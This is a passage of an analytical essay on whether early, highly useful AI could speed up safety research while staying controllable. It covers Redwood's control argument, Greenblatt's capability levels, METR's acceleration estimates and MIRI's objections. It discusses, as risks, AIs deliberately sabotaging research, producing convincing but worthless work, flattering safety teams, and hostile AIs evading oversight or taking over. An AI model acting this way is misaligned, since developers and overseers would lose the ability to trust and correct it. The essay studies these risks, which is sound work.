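The failures that matter most may also have no tests. Chen and colleagues note that some will be new, and others will have seemed too minor in weaker models to test for. Some may appear only after an AI has worked alone for days, so each experiment would take far longer than half an hour. The researchers worry that safety would then improve more slowly than capability, because feedback on capability is easier to get. They also didn't check whether their fixes survive extensive further training on other tasks.

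An earlier study by Anthropic found that automated research was already practical on problems where someone can grade the outcome. It similarly concluded that the bottleneck was moving from having and testing ideas to designing good measures of success. To reduce the risk substantially, an AI would probably have to help design those measures too.

So the study doesn't show that Opus 4.8 is transformatively useful, but it doesn't quite show the opposite either, because five copies working for two days on each failure is far short of full deployment, and the study covered only one of the six kinds of work on Karnofsky's list.

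### Capability and delivered usefulness

A risk may never fall even if an AI is capable of reducing it. *The Case Against AI Control Research* (Wentworth, 2025), a critique of Redwood's wider research programme, describes how this might happen. A company builds an early transformatively useful AI and asks it how to make superintelligence safe. The AI produces what Wentworth calls "slop", work that looks fine at first glance but is worthless. Nobody can test the answer without building a superintelligence and risking everyone's lives, so the company believes it has a solution, goes ahead, and learns too late that the solution doesn't work.

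In other versions of the story, the AI does good work, or could have done. The company may never ask for it, or its leaders may want a safety project only for appearances. A large organisation may weaken the solution until it no longer works. Or the AI may flatter the safety team by finding clever arguments for ideas they already like.

If the AI can produce only slop, it isn't capable of reducing the risk, so it was never transformatively useful and the company was wrong to think it was. If the AI does good work that everyone ignores, it meets the definition, and the failure is the company's. The definition is harder to apply to an AI that could do good research but has learned in training to produce whatever looks convincing. Whether that AI is "capable" depends on whether anyone knows how to get it to do the good research.

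Some evidence suggests that the problem is real. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, a set of three case studies from Arcadia Impact, reports that each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes full of jargon, and that researchers who read them often got the wrong impression.

According to *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, the scores the AIs were trying to raise were also often a poor match for the intent of the task.

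*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives reasons to expect AIs to do worse than people at research that is hard to check. Training and selection remove the mistakes that reviewers notice, so the remaining mistakes are the ones reviewers miss, and these may not look like human mistakes. Some of the AIs' arguments may be too hard for any human to review. Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement among a hundred copies is much weaker evidence than agreement among a hundred people.

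Shlegeris replied in the comments that Wentworth's essay was a reasonable account of the main limitations of his own approach. He said he wanted more work on getting useful research out of AIs, whether or not they are working against their developers. He still thought it well worth preventing early AIs from deliberately sabotaging research. About eight months later, Wentworth commented that Shlegeris hadn't really argued against the core of the critique, and that he himself hadn't argued strongly against Shlegeris's main point either.

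A more direct reply is that AIs can help with the checking. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes having automated researchers do a huge amount of experimental work on ways of evaluating research. For example, they could plant known errors in hundreds of papers and measure which review methods catch them. Chen and colleagues' AIs did well on this kind of problem, where the outcome can be graded. Such experiments would help less with kinds of errors that nobody has thought to plant.

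Wentworth's objection also applies much more to some of Karnofsky's tasks than to others. A theory of how to make superintelligence safe may be impossible to test in advance, but a security team can check whether a patch stops an attack. An AI that made the world's important software much harder to break into might reduce the risk from later AIs a good deal, even if its alignment research was worthless.

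## How much faster research would have to go

Redwood thinks an AI is most likely to become transformatively useful by speeding up research and some other tasks, though better security alone might reduce the risk. A speedup of "perhaps 30x", the figure Redwood gives, would mean doing a year's research in about 12 days. That figure is a guess at what would be enough, so an AI that sped research up only 20x could still qualify.

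### Three months of preparation, 30 years of research

To illustrate what such a speed-up would achieve, Redwood Research imagines a company that needs three months to set up its safety measures before it can put its AI to work. The company then wants to do enough research to make everything people had done before obsolete, which would take it 30 years without AI. If preparation takes S years, the research would take W years unaided, and AI speeds up the research by a factor of k, the total time in years is:

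S + W ÷ k

| Speed-up (k) | Time spent on research | Total, with three months' preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 years | 15.25 years |
| 10 | 3 years | 3.25 years |
| 30 | 1 year | 1.25 years |
| 3,000 | 4 days | 0.26 years |

Going from 2x to 30x saves 14 years, but going from 30x to 3,000x saves only about one more, because no AI can bring the total below three months. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the part of a job you can't speed up limits how fast the whole job can go. Redwood concludes that a company might not gain much from AIs far stronger than the first transformatively useful ones, and those AIs might be much more dangerous.

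The limit is real, but Redwood's numbers don't support the conclusion very strongly. At a 30x speed-up, the research still takes four times as long as the preparation. Preparation takes longer than the research only when the speed-up passes 120x (W ÷ S).

How much a year's saving matters also depends on how much time the company has. Redwood guesses that the leading developers will have one to three years before AIs from other developers pose a large risk. To finish in time, a company needs a speed-up of about 11x if it has a three-year lead, 17x if it has two years, and 40x if it has one. With a one-year lead, a company whose AI speeds up research 30x would finish three months too late, while one with a 3,000x speed-up would finish almost nine months early.

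The 30 years and the three months are both illustrative, and the conclusion depends heavily on them:

| Preparation and unaided research | Total at 2x | At 10x | At 30x | At 3,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months, 30 years | 15.25 years | 3.25 years | 1.25 years | 0.26 years |
| 2 years, 30 years | 17 years | 5 years | 3 years | 2.01 years |
| 3 months, 5 years | 2.75 years | 0.75 years | 0.42 years | 0.25 years |
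| 3 months, 300 years | 150.25 years | 30.25 years | 10.25 years | 0.35 years |

If the research would take only five years unaided, a 3,000x AI saves two months compared with a 30x AI, and hardly any company would take a large risk to save that little time. If it would take 300 years, the 3,000x AI saves almost ten years. Someone as pessimistic as MIRI about the difficulty of the problem could therefore accept the formula and conclude that 30x is nowhere near enough.

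The formula also holds only if AI speeds up all of the research equally. Suppose one of the 30 years is spent waiting for experiments that nobody can shorten, and AI does the other 29 years' work 30 times faster. The research then takes almost two years, an overall speed-up of only about 15x. A 3,000x AI would still need slightly more than a year. Such waiting has the same effect as a longer preparation, so it strengthens Redwood's argument against much stronger AIs, but also makes an overall 30x speed-up harder to reach.

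### From more code to faster progress

People who say AI has made research several times faster may mean that staff write more code, that they get more research done, or that AI itself improves faster. A very large increase in the amount of code can produce quite a small increase in overall progress.

Anthropic reports that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff each added about eight times as much code per day to the company's software as they did before 2025. In a note published that July, METR (2026) estimated what this means for a researcher's total output. The calculation assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, and that code and other work combine according to a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas:

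research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5

If the amount of code rises eightfold and nothing else changes, research output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.83. This assumes that a new line of code is worth as much as an old one, and not everyone at METR accepted the conclusion. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same purpose. People also have it write things they wouldn't have bothered to write by hand, such as an extra chart or a small tool they use for one afternoon. If half the new code is worthless, the real increase is fourfold and research output doubles.

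Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood gives a way to get from research labour to overall progress in *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration*. He assumes that two-fifths of AI progress comes from better software and the rest from more computing power, which faster researchers do little to increase in the short run. Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, so they lose part of their gain to waiting. If AI makes research labour L times faster and waiting costs a fraction t of the gain, overall progress speeds up by:

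1 + 2/5 × (L − 1) × (1 − t)

Suppose waiting costs a quarter of the gain. The 2.83x from METR's calculation becomes about 1.5x, and the more cautious 2x becomes 1.3x. So eight times as much code could mean that AI improves only 30% to 50% faster. (The gains add up here because software and hardware improve side by side. In Redwood's example, the research has to wait for the preparation.)

Anthropic has run into some of these limits. Once Claude was writing most of the code, human review became the constraint, which the company called a textbook case of Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports from the company's own data that by August 2026, employees' AI agents were working six hours for every hour an employee worked. Even non-technical employees would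 have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

Independent measurements of individual productivity are poor. In METR's (2026) spring survey of AI use, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. An experiment that compares work with and without AI should be more reliable, but METR (2026) reported in February that many software developers had refused to take part in its new one because they didn't want to work without AI. The people who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the experiment would tend to underestimate the speed-up.

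### Greenblatt's levels

"Transformatively useful" is a single threshold, but a 3x AI and a 1,000x AI may call for very different precautions. Greenblatt therefore divides AIs into levels, the lower ones defined by how much they speed up the labour in AI research and development. A 3x AI is as useful to an AI company as having all its employees run three times faster. The baseline is employees with only the AI that was publicly available in January 2023. Greenblatt assumes that the company has about six months to adapt to the AI and can spend as much on running it as on salaries.

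| Level | What Greenblatt expects it to be like | His guess for overall AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 3x AI | About as smart as a weak junior engineer at Google, but very fast, knowledgeable and persistent, with occasional stupid mistakes | 1.6x |
| 10x AI | About as smart as a median engineer at a top AI company, though still somewhat less reliable | 3.2x |
| Top-human-expert-dominating AI | Better than the best experts at virtually all mental work, at least twice as fast, and at most five times as expensive | Very unclear, with some rough estimates near 15x |
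| Very generally superhuman AI | Far more capable than people at virtually all mental work | No guess |

Greenblatt chose AI research because AIs that speed it up could quickly lead to much more capable ones. He notes that some people define "AGI" to mean the same as his third level, but he prefers a separate term with a precise definition. The lower levels also help in discussing precautions, since a method that keeps a 3x AI safe may fail with an AI that outperforms every expert.

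He considered classifying AIs instead by the length of the tasks they can do, but he doubts that length matters most and has little sense of how to measure it. He also considered describing how intelligent an AI seems, but people disagree radically about that. He decided against using the speed-up of overall progress because the same AI could then count as more capable at a company with more chips.

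Greenblatt's definition is weakest on what counts as labour. A reader pointed out that companies now train their best models with data and grades from other AIs. If a company couldn't have made a comparable model without those AIs, even with employees who worked twice as fast, then fairly unimpressive AIs were already providing more than a 2x speed-up. Greenblatt replied that he meant only work that employees would do or typically do, and admitted that this made the definition less precise. The reader then raised the opposite problem, that an AI might be mediocre at human work but so good at mass-producing training exercises for other AIs that progress speeds up dramatically anyway. Greenblatt's levels would then understate how much that AI mattered.

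Greenblatt later wished he had added a level for AIs that can fully automate AI research. That level would probably come below his third, perhaps far below it, because an AI could do all the research and still be worse than people at something else, such as interpreting images.

Redwood's 30x is near the top of this scale. Greenblatt guesses that AIs at his third level might speed up research labour more than thirtyfold, but overall AI progress might be only 15 times faster. If Redwood's figure applies to labour, a 30x AI would have to be roughly as good as the best human experts. If it includes the time spent waiting for computers, the AI might have to be even better, at least for research that needs as much computing power as AI development does. Some safety research needs much less, so a weaker AI might be enough for that work.

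### Where current systems stand

The best evidence about current systems is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks at the company, where they studied test results for unreleased models and interviewed about 15 staff. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. The true figure could easily be 1.3x or 3x.

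METR was confident that faster growth in training compute hadn't caused the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that a hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough may have started it, but that these can't explain why it has lasted so long. METR's best guess is that about 80% of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's use of its own AI. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before, AI would account for a speed-up of about 1.7x.

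METR derived the 1.9x estimate from Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x, and a range of 1.1x to 2.9x from other ways of analysing the data. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4x. The index covers only tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement. Infobae reports METR's warning that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster.

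Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research, though "it's hard to say exactly how much", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

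Anthropic's staff gave much higher estimates in informal polls in October, saying the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a speedup for one person isn't the same as a speedup for the whole company.

Inverting Greenblatt's formula gives a rough position for these models on his scale. If AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, and waiting for computing power removes a quarter of the gain, AI must be speeding up research labour by about 3.3x. The ends of METR's range give 1.8x and 6.3x. Anthropic's best internal models are therefore probably close to 3x AIs and well short of 10x AIs. They may be somewhat higher on the scale than this, since METR compares them with a period when staff already had some help from AI.

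These models don't seem much like weak junior engineers, though. A commenter on Greenblatt's post thought that o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, already seemed as smart as a slightly above-average junior hire at Google, and current models are far more capable. If it took AIs this good to reach 3x, then 10x and 30x may also require more ability than Greenblatt guessed. But he underestimated how large the speed-up would be in 2026. He had expected only 1.15x to 1.3x, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

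### Anthropic's own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at the point where AI-assisted research doubles the pace of progress. The company has changed its assessment several times in a few months:

- In August 2026, its risk report concluded that its models hadn't reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
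- In September, its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document that reports the model's safety tests, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5x, according to thezvi.
- Its card for a smaller model, Haiku 5.5, gave 1.7x. Infobae explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer, unreleased models.
- On 9 November, its card for Mythos 5.2 concluded that this model hadn't met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".
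- On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress.

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the two November statements are compatible, since one is about a single released model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. The uncertainty in all of these estimates is also large compared with their distance from the threshold. METR's central figures imply a speedup of about 1.7x from AI alone, slightly less than a doubling, but a few reasonable changes to the analysis would raise that above 2x.

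Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that, by Anthropic's own figures, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude at least collaborates on more than 90% of the work but does none of it fully autonomously.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic produced these figures. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July and sorted them into several hundred categories. Claude then investigated how people did the tasks, and a separate Claude model rated how automated each one was. An AI rating its own importance isn't ideal, though Anthropic could have asked people to check a sample, and a mistake in either direction seems possible.

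A share of the work is also different from a speed-up. If the 26% corresponded to working time and Claude had reduced it to nothing without affecting the rest, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, the other 74% would also have to go about one and a half times as fast. Since that wouldn't require full autonomy, the lack of it isn't very reassuring. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking that progress could accelerate substantially before AI had automated all the research.

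If safety research went only twice as fast, far short of 30x, the company in Redwood's example would need more than 15 years. But the pace has changed quickly. Earlier in 2026, Todd thought AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress much (*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*). By November, according to thezvi, Todd was extrapolating Anthropic's index to suggest that Claude would be leading Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and might have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. METR saw no evidence of a bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, though it wasn't confident about this.

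The last few tasks to be automated matter most for this kind of extrapolation. Even with Claude doing its share instantly, a 30x speed-up requires people to do no more than about 3% of the research at their old speed. The tasks they keep until the end will probably be the hardest for AI.

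## Dangerous, useful, uncontrollable, and the order in which they arrive

An AI that could speed up safety research thirtyfold could probably also do enormous harm. Redwood Research argues that developers could still get useful work out of the first such AIs, and its argument depends on the order in which AIs acquire three properties. One is being transformatively useful. The other two are:

- Very dangerous: the AI could cause an existential catastrophe if nobody took countermeasures.
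- Uncontrollable: the AI is so capable that restriction and oversight alone can't keep it safe.

Redwood expects companies to build AIs that are both very dangerous and transformatively useful before they build any that are uncontrollable. If that is right, there is a range of capability in which AI could greatly reduce later risks and would be a serious threat without safeguards, but people could still control it.

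### What "uncontrollable" means

None of these properties depends on an AI's goals. Redwood calls "uncontrollable" jargon, because the word usually describes actual misbehavior, while Redwood uses it only for what would happen if an AI tried to disobey. A weak AI that ignores every instruction is therefore controllable, since its owner can switch it off. An AI that has never disobeyed anyone may be uncontrollable, though Redwood points out that it could still be safe because it is aligned.

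A few imaginary AIs show how the properties can come apart:

| | Very dangerous | Transformatively useful | Uncontrollable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot that drafts letters | No | No | No |
| An AI that can design lethal viruses and do nothing else | Yes | No | Probably not |
| An AI as good as a top scientist, running as thousands of cheap copies | Probably | Probably | Probably not, if Redwood is right |
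| A superintelligence that is completely loyal to its developers | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Whether an AI is uncontrollable also depends on who is running it. Redwood's test is whether controlling the AI is feasible, and a rich company with a large security staff might be able to control an AI that a start-up couldn't.

The threshold can also move over time. Redwood doesn't expect restriction and oversight to work for arbitrarily powerful AIs, because the overseers are people and the weaker AIs they trust, and at some point the strongest AI will be too far ahead of them. If the trusted AIs got better, people could presumably control somewhat stronger AIs.

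### The argument in steps

Redwood's argument has four steps, though it leaves the last one mostly implicit:

1. The work that would substantially reduce the risk from later AIs takes quite general abilities.
2. Those abilities are enough to make an AI very dangerous.
3. The work doesn't require an AI so capable that it is uncontrollable.
4. AI improves smoothly enough for companies to build something between the two levels.

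For the first step, Redwood goes back to Karnofsky's list of tasks, which ranges from alignment research to enforcing agreements. It expects the earliest very useful AIs to have broad knowledge, understand and make complicated plans, write software, reason about research, and communicate well. It also expects them to have "situational awareness", meaning they know things like what they are and who is running them.

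This seems right for an AI that does everything on the list, but less clearly so for one that does a single task. An AI that was brilliant at finding security holes in software might make the world much safer even if it couldn't make complicated plans or persuade anyone.

The second step is that an AI with all these abilities could do terrible damage. Redwood thinks Karnofsky's tasks are about as difficult as surviving and spreading as an independent agent, quickly gaining power and influence, and using them to achieve long-term goals. This comparison is plausible, but an AI that spreads across the internet and makes money from fraud is still far from being able to wipe out humanity. That gap looks smaller for a transformatively useful AI, since a company would be running a great many copies of it.

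The phrase "if nobody took countermeasures" most naturally means that the developer takes no special precautions while the rest of society carries on as usual. If it meant that police forces, antivirus companies and armies all did nothing, quite modest AIs would count as very dangerous.

However, the second step doesn't need much defending, because if it is wrong, the first transformatively useful AIs won't be very dangerous and there is less reason to worry.

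### The weakest step

The third step is the weakest, and the whole argument depends on it. Redwood supports it by considering two cases. In one, the AI has qualitatively wildly superhuman skills in a field such as hacking or persuasion, meaning it can do things that a team of people couldn't do or understand even with months of effort. Redwood concedes that restriction and oversight would probably fail against such an AI, and relies on the claim that early transformatively useful AIs won't have such skills.

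In the other case, the AI lacks such skills, and Redwood thinks it would have great difficulty getting past a careful company's precautions. Redwood admits that this belief is "harder for us to succinctly justify". It comes from thinking through many possible situations and repeatedly concluding that the AI would probably fail. Redwood also says that, under some conditions, the AI could defeat any one of the precautions Redwood has thought of.

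This judgement is some evidence, because experienced people often have good judgement that they can't fully explain. But a reader can't check it as they could check a proof or an experiment, and the people who made it had a research programme that depended on it. The conclusion also covers only careful companies. A company that took few precautions could lose control of an AI well within the manageable range.

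AIs that count as "manageable" can still be dangerous. Suppose a company's tests suggest that if its AIs were working against it, the chance of a catastrophe would be below 1%. Redwood thinks the real chance would probably be 5% to 20%, because the tests could be wrong. The overall risk is lower if the AIs may well be loyal. For example, if there is a 10% chance that they are hostile and a 10% chance that hostile AIs would cause a catastrophe, the overall risk is 1%.

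The fourth step fails if a company skips the range, because a useful and manageable system that was possible but never built would not help.

### A hostile genius and a thousand fast ones

A reader of Redwood's post suggested applying the three properties to people. The reader thought John von Neumann, the mathematician who helped design the atomic bomb, seemed both very dangerous and transformatively useful. He might also be uncontrollable, the reader thought, since people built the bomb and used it.

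Von Neumann doesn't clearly have any of the three properties. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people and would probably have succeeded without him, and the atomic bomb has not so far caused an existential catastrophe. His work on the project doesn't show that he was uncontrollable, because he was doing what his government wanted.

A better test is someone equally gifted who secretly works against his employer, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs, who worked on the same project, nearly fits that description. He did valuable work on the bomb while passing its secrets to the Soviet Union, and the British authorities didn't get a confession from him until 1950. His case shows that people can get excellent work out of someone who is betraying them and fail to notice the betrayal for years. It also shows that one brilliant man can do great damage without coming anywhere near destroying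 everything.

However, a company would have far more than one copy of its best AI. The reply to the reader therefore compared AIs to uploads, hypothetical computer copies of human minds. According to the reply, Redwood's researchers often use this comparison, and they think restriction and oversight would probably work for uploads that ran 30 times faster than ordinary people and cost much less.

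A thousand hostile uploads, each thinking 30 times faster than a human, are a much harder test than a lone genius. Together they would do 30,000 years of thinking every year, and each would have ten days to think during its human managers' eight-hour workday. They would surely be very dangerous. They would also be extremely useful, though research that has to wait for experiments wouldn't go 30 times faster. But each of their ideas would still be one that a person could have had and another person could understand.

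If Redwood is right about uploads, speed and numbers alone don't make minds uncontrollable, even when they are enough to make them dangerous. The comparison shows that the three properties can arrive in the order Redwood expects. It is much weaker evidence that they will, because nobody has ever managed an upload, and an AI's mix of abilities could differ greatly from a person's. Redwood's researchers also usually imagine uploads that can be retrained, which human employees can't be.

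### How long the range might last

Redwood thinks it reasonably likely that the range will be too short, perhaps six months or a year, if companies improve AI as fast as they can. This estimate is a guess from January 2024.

In Redwood's example, a company needs 15 months to do 30 years' worth of research: three months to prepare, then 12 months of research at 30 times the usual speed. If the company had only six months, it would get through seven and a half years' worth. In a year it would get through about 22 years' worth. So even on Redwood's numbers, a company going at full speed would reach uncontrollable AI before it had finished the research. If it could delay uncontrollable AI for three years, it could do more than 80 years' worth.

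One reason to expect a short range is that the AIs in it would speed up AI development. Suppose unaided researchers would need five years to get from the first transformatively useful AI to the first uncontrollable one. If AI made progress 1.7 times as fast, which is roughly what METR's figures for Anthropic imply, they would need just under three years. Greenblatt roughly estimates that AIs able to outperform the best human experts would make overall progress about 15 times as fast, which would cut the five years to four months.

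Redwood therefore relies on companies delaying uncontrollable AI. It thinks they could plausibly do so for at least several years, partly because it expects the top developers to have a lead of one to three years. It also thinks useful AIs could help lengthen the delay by producing clear evidence of the risks, helping governments enforce their policies, and finding better ways to track computing power, which might make restrictions easier to accept. Redwood thinks political support is only somewhat harder to turn into delay than into money or computing power.

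Few of the important jobs need much stronger AI, so building it could wait. Redwood says people will almost certainly want to build wildly superhuman systems eventually, but could first spend decades using transformatively useful AIs to solve many other problems. It thinks the main reason to rush would be that somebody else was building such systems too.

That seems a good argument for humanity as a whole, but less so for a single company. If a company is six months ahead and stops for three years, its rivals will probably pass it in the first year, and the world will have gained about six months. To get the several years that Redwood hopes for, either the leading companies have to agree to stop or a government has to make them.

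### Useful only when already overwhelming

Some people think this range doesn't exist, because they expect AIs to become really useful for safety only when they are far too capable to manage. *Can we get an AI to do our alignment homework for us*, a LessWrong discussion that began in February 2024, takes its name from a frequent claim by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI that we can't. OpenAI disagreed at the time. It had set up a "Superalignment" team in July 2023 to work on steering superintelligent AI, but disbanded the team ten months later, after a wave of resignations, according to MIRI.

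One answer in the discussion is that any AI smart enough to be truly dangerous is easily smart enough to do the homework. An AI that could destroy humanity would have no trouble understanding that people didn't want this, or working out what they wanted instead. The answer doesn't address whether anyone could safely use such an AI before the homework was done. It reasons from dangerous to useful, the reverse of Redwood's second step. If both inferences hold, AI becomes dangerous and useful at the same time, but it may or may not be uncontrollable by then.

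Critics of Redwood's view argue that an AI able to solve alignment would already be dangerous. Alignment research requires thinking for a long time about what goals AIs actually have and how those differ from what people intended. An AI that was good at this would soon notice that its own goals differed from its developers' goals, and it would understand AI well enough to design a successor that shared its own. The range of capability that is enough to solve alignment but not enough to rebel would be narrow, and companies racing to build more capable AI would probably overshoot it.

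MIRI likewise calls plans to align superintelligence with help from unaligned AIs "unsound", because it thinks it is hazardous to give them work as complex as alignment research.

Greenblatt agrees that AIs trusted with all of the safety work could take over if they were misaligned, almost by definition. He also doesn't count on AIs failing to notice their own aims, and thinks people could get useful work out of AIs that know they are misaligned. But he disputes that people have to hand over the work all at once. Less capable AIs could do a large part of it while people kept the rest, and this could in effect multiply the effort that goes into making the next AIs trustworthy.

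Those next AIs might be uncontrollable in Redwood's sense but still safe because they were aligned. Greenblatt thinks it could be much easier to align AIs that are only just good enough to take over the research than to align wildly superhuman ones. His critics doubt this because nobody knows how to give even a weak AI a specific goal. They also expect a method that really worked on a weak AI to mostly work on a strong one.

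Which side is right depends largely on what the remaining problems require. If they mostly require a lot of competent work, thousands of AIs at the level of good researchers would help enormously. If they require an insight that no living scientist is capable of, no number of such AIs may be enough, and the first AI that could help might also be too capable in other ways for people to control. People disagree about what the problems require partly because nobody has solved them yet.

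AIs already seem to be speeding up research at Anthropic, and Chen and colleagues' automated researchers found better fixes than people did for several known kinds of bad behaviour, although nobody thinks those systems could overpower humanity. This looks different from what we should expect if progress is gradual and AI is useless until it is overwhelming, which is a period in which AIs are dangerous but not much help. But these AIs are a long way from providing a thirtyfold speed-up, so the hardest part of the work could still require overwhelming AI.

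### Starting the chain

Another answer in the "alignment homework" discussion describes every possible AI by its capability and its "alignability", or how easy it is to align. At any given time, people can reliably align only the AIs that are easy enough. A capable enough AI could align a slightly stronger one, which could align a stronger one still, and so on. The question is whether any AI is both easy enough for people to align and capable enough to start this chain.

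The person who proposed this picture suspected that the first AI capable of starting the chain would be quite hard to align, but thought it worth trying anyway. Better alignment research would help by letting people start with an AI that is harder to align.

Later steps in the chain could go wrong too. A small flaw might be harmless in the first AI but disastrous in the much stronger AI it helped to build. Another answer compares this to an archer whose aim is slightly off, so that the arrow lands close to the bullseye from a few feet away but misses badly from many yards. Even if the flaws didn't grow, the risk would add up. If each step had a 95% chance of succeeding, a chain of ten would succeed only about 60% of the time.

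Redwood's argument avoids the first of these problems because it doesn't require the first useful AIs to be aligned. But it does require people to get good work out of AIs whose goals may not include it. One participant in the discussion pointed out that language models were more likely to write correct code if the user promised them a $200 tip. The models could already write correct code, but nobody had trained them to do it reliably. If the same is true of safety research, AIs will become useful for it somewhat later than they become capable of it, and the usable part of the range will be shorter.

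Another answer is that AI can do this homework only for people who could have done it anyway. An organisation that ignores warnings and can't tell good safety work from bad will make the same mistakes faster with AI. A good reply in the same thread is that if people couldn't check human safety research properly even with plenty of time, a long pause in AI development wouldn't save them either. This is a particular problem for MIRI, which hopes that a long delay would let several generations of researchers work on alignment.

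Joe Carlsmith uses the term "AI for AI safety" for using AI labour to improve civilisation's ability to handle the alignment problem. He treats automated alignment research, the subject of *Can we safely automate alignment research*, as an especially important part of this broader project. The distinction matters because most of the objections are about alignment research. If AIs could secure the world's software or help verify an international agreement before they could do original alignment research, they might become transformatively useful well before they were capable of anything overwhelming.

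### Crossed too fast to use

Even if the range exists, AI might pass through it too quickly for anyone to benefit. *AGI Ruin*, an older statement of this view, gives the example of AlphaZero, which after about a day of playing against itself surpassed everything people had learned about Go. MIRI adds that developers can redesign and update an AI even while it is in use, and an AI that improves itself also gets better at making further improvements.

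Go is a favourable example for this argument because a program can play millions of games a day, and each game has a clear winner. Safety research has no such clear measure of success, and much of it has to wait for experiments. AI research is somewhere in between, which is a good reason to take a range of a few months seriously but not much reason to expect one of a few days.

MIRI's more important claim is that a longer range wouldn't help as much as it seems. It thinks many of the problems with superintelligence don't appear in weaker, safe systems, so people would have to solve them on the "first critical try". An AI with no real chance of taking over is in a fundamentally different situation from one that has a chance. MIRI compares testing the weaker AI to giving a candidate for high office power in a board game, where the candidate knows you are watching and you would learn nothing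 about how they would use real power.

In the comments, a defender of the essay compared this to raising a dragon in a city. However much experience people have with the baby, they don't find out what the adult will do until it is strong enough to burn the city down.

That is a strong point about the last step, but it seems too pessimistic about the earlier ones. The range includes AIs that are dangerous and may be misaligned, and studying these should teach people more than studying harmless ones. Shlegeris thinks several years with his "human-level-ish" AIs would change the situation a great deal, partly because researchers could see when serious misalignment appears. One reply from his side estimated that three years of this would make an AI takeover about three times less likely.

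The two camps are closer on the overall danger than this dispute suggests. Shlegeris puts the chance of an AI takeover at about 35%. MIRI's research leaders would put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively soon. The estimates measure different things, but neither risk would be acceptable for any other technology.

They also agree that nobody should build superintelligence soon. MIRI wants a worldwide halt, at least until there is a scientific consensus that people can build it without destroying themselves, while Redwood wants companies to hold off for as long as weaker AIs can solve the critical problems. They disagree about whether to build the AIs in between. MIRI thinks waiting to see what happens is probably not survivable, because nobody can predict where the point of no return is. Redwood thinks the point at which an AI becomes uncontrollable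 should be a somewhat clearer line than some other standards, because people can test for it. But a company that plans to stop just short of that point will have to rely on tests that Redwood itself estimates could understate the danger by a factor of five to twenty.

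## What "qualitatively wildly superhuman" means

Redwood Research hopes the first useful AIs will lack "qualitatively wildly superhuman" skills, a phrase with a fairly exact meaning. A skill counts only if a team of people couldn't do the same thing, or couldn't understand the result, even with months of time and access to tools.

### A harder test than beating the best person

An AI is better than the best person at a task if it outperforms that person on equal terms, but Redwood's comparison gives the people large advantages. They work as a team for months and can try again when something fails. Five people working full-time for six months put in about 5,000 hours, more than a thousand times what one expert puts in during an afternoon.

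| What the AI does | Better than the best person? | Beyond a team with months and tools? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies two 50-digit numbers in a millisecond | Yes | No |
| Reads 2,000 papers on a disease overnight and summarises them accurately | Yes | No |
| Finds in a minute a software flaw that a skilled team would find in two weeks | Yes | No |
| Designs a protein that works, though no team can explain how after a year of study | Yes | Yes |

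An AI could therefore be the best hacker in the world by a wide margin and still not be wildly superhuman at hacking.

Keep the Future Human's *What are AGI and superintelligence?* also compares AI with groups of people, using "superintelligence" for AI that goes beyond what large collections of top human experts could do together. That term describes an AI's overall intelligence, while Redwood's phrase applies to one skill at a time, so an AI could be wildly superhuman at designing proteins and very bad at planning a journey.

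*Superhuman isn't well specified* argues that words like "superhuman" reduce many dimensions to a yes or no, and that narrower questions are usually better. Redwood's standard is narrower than most, but it doesn't specify the team's size, skill, or tools. The tools matter most. If they include an AI as strong as the one being tested, the team can match almost anything by asking that AI for help, and no skill would ever meet the standard. If they include only weaker AIs, a skill might meet the standard in 2026 but not in 2028, because the team's tools had improved.

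### Three forms

Redwood describes three ways in which an AI could have such a skill:

- Open mystery. The AI's work is beyond human understanding, and people know this. They use it anyway, because doing without it would put them too far behind.
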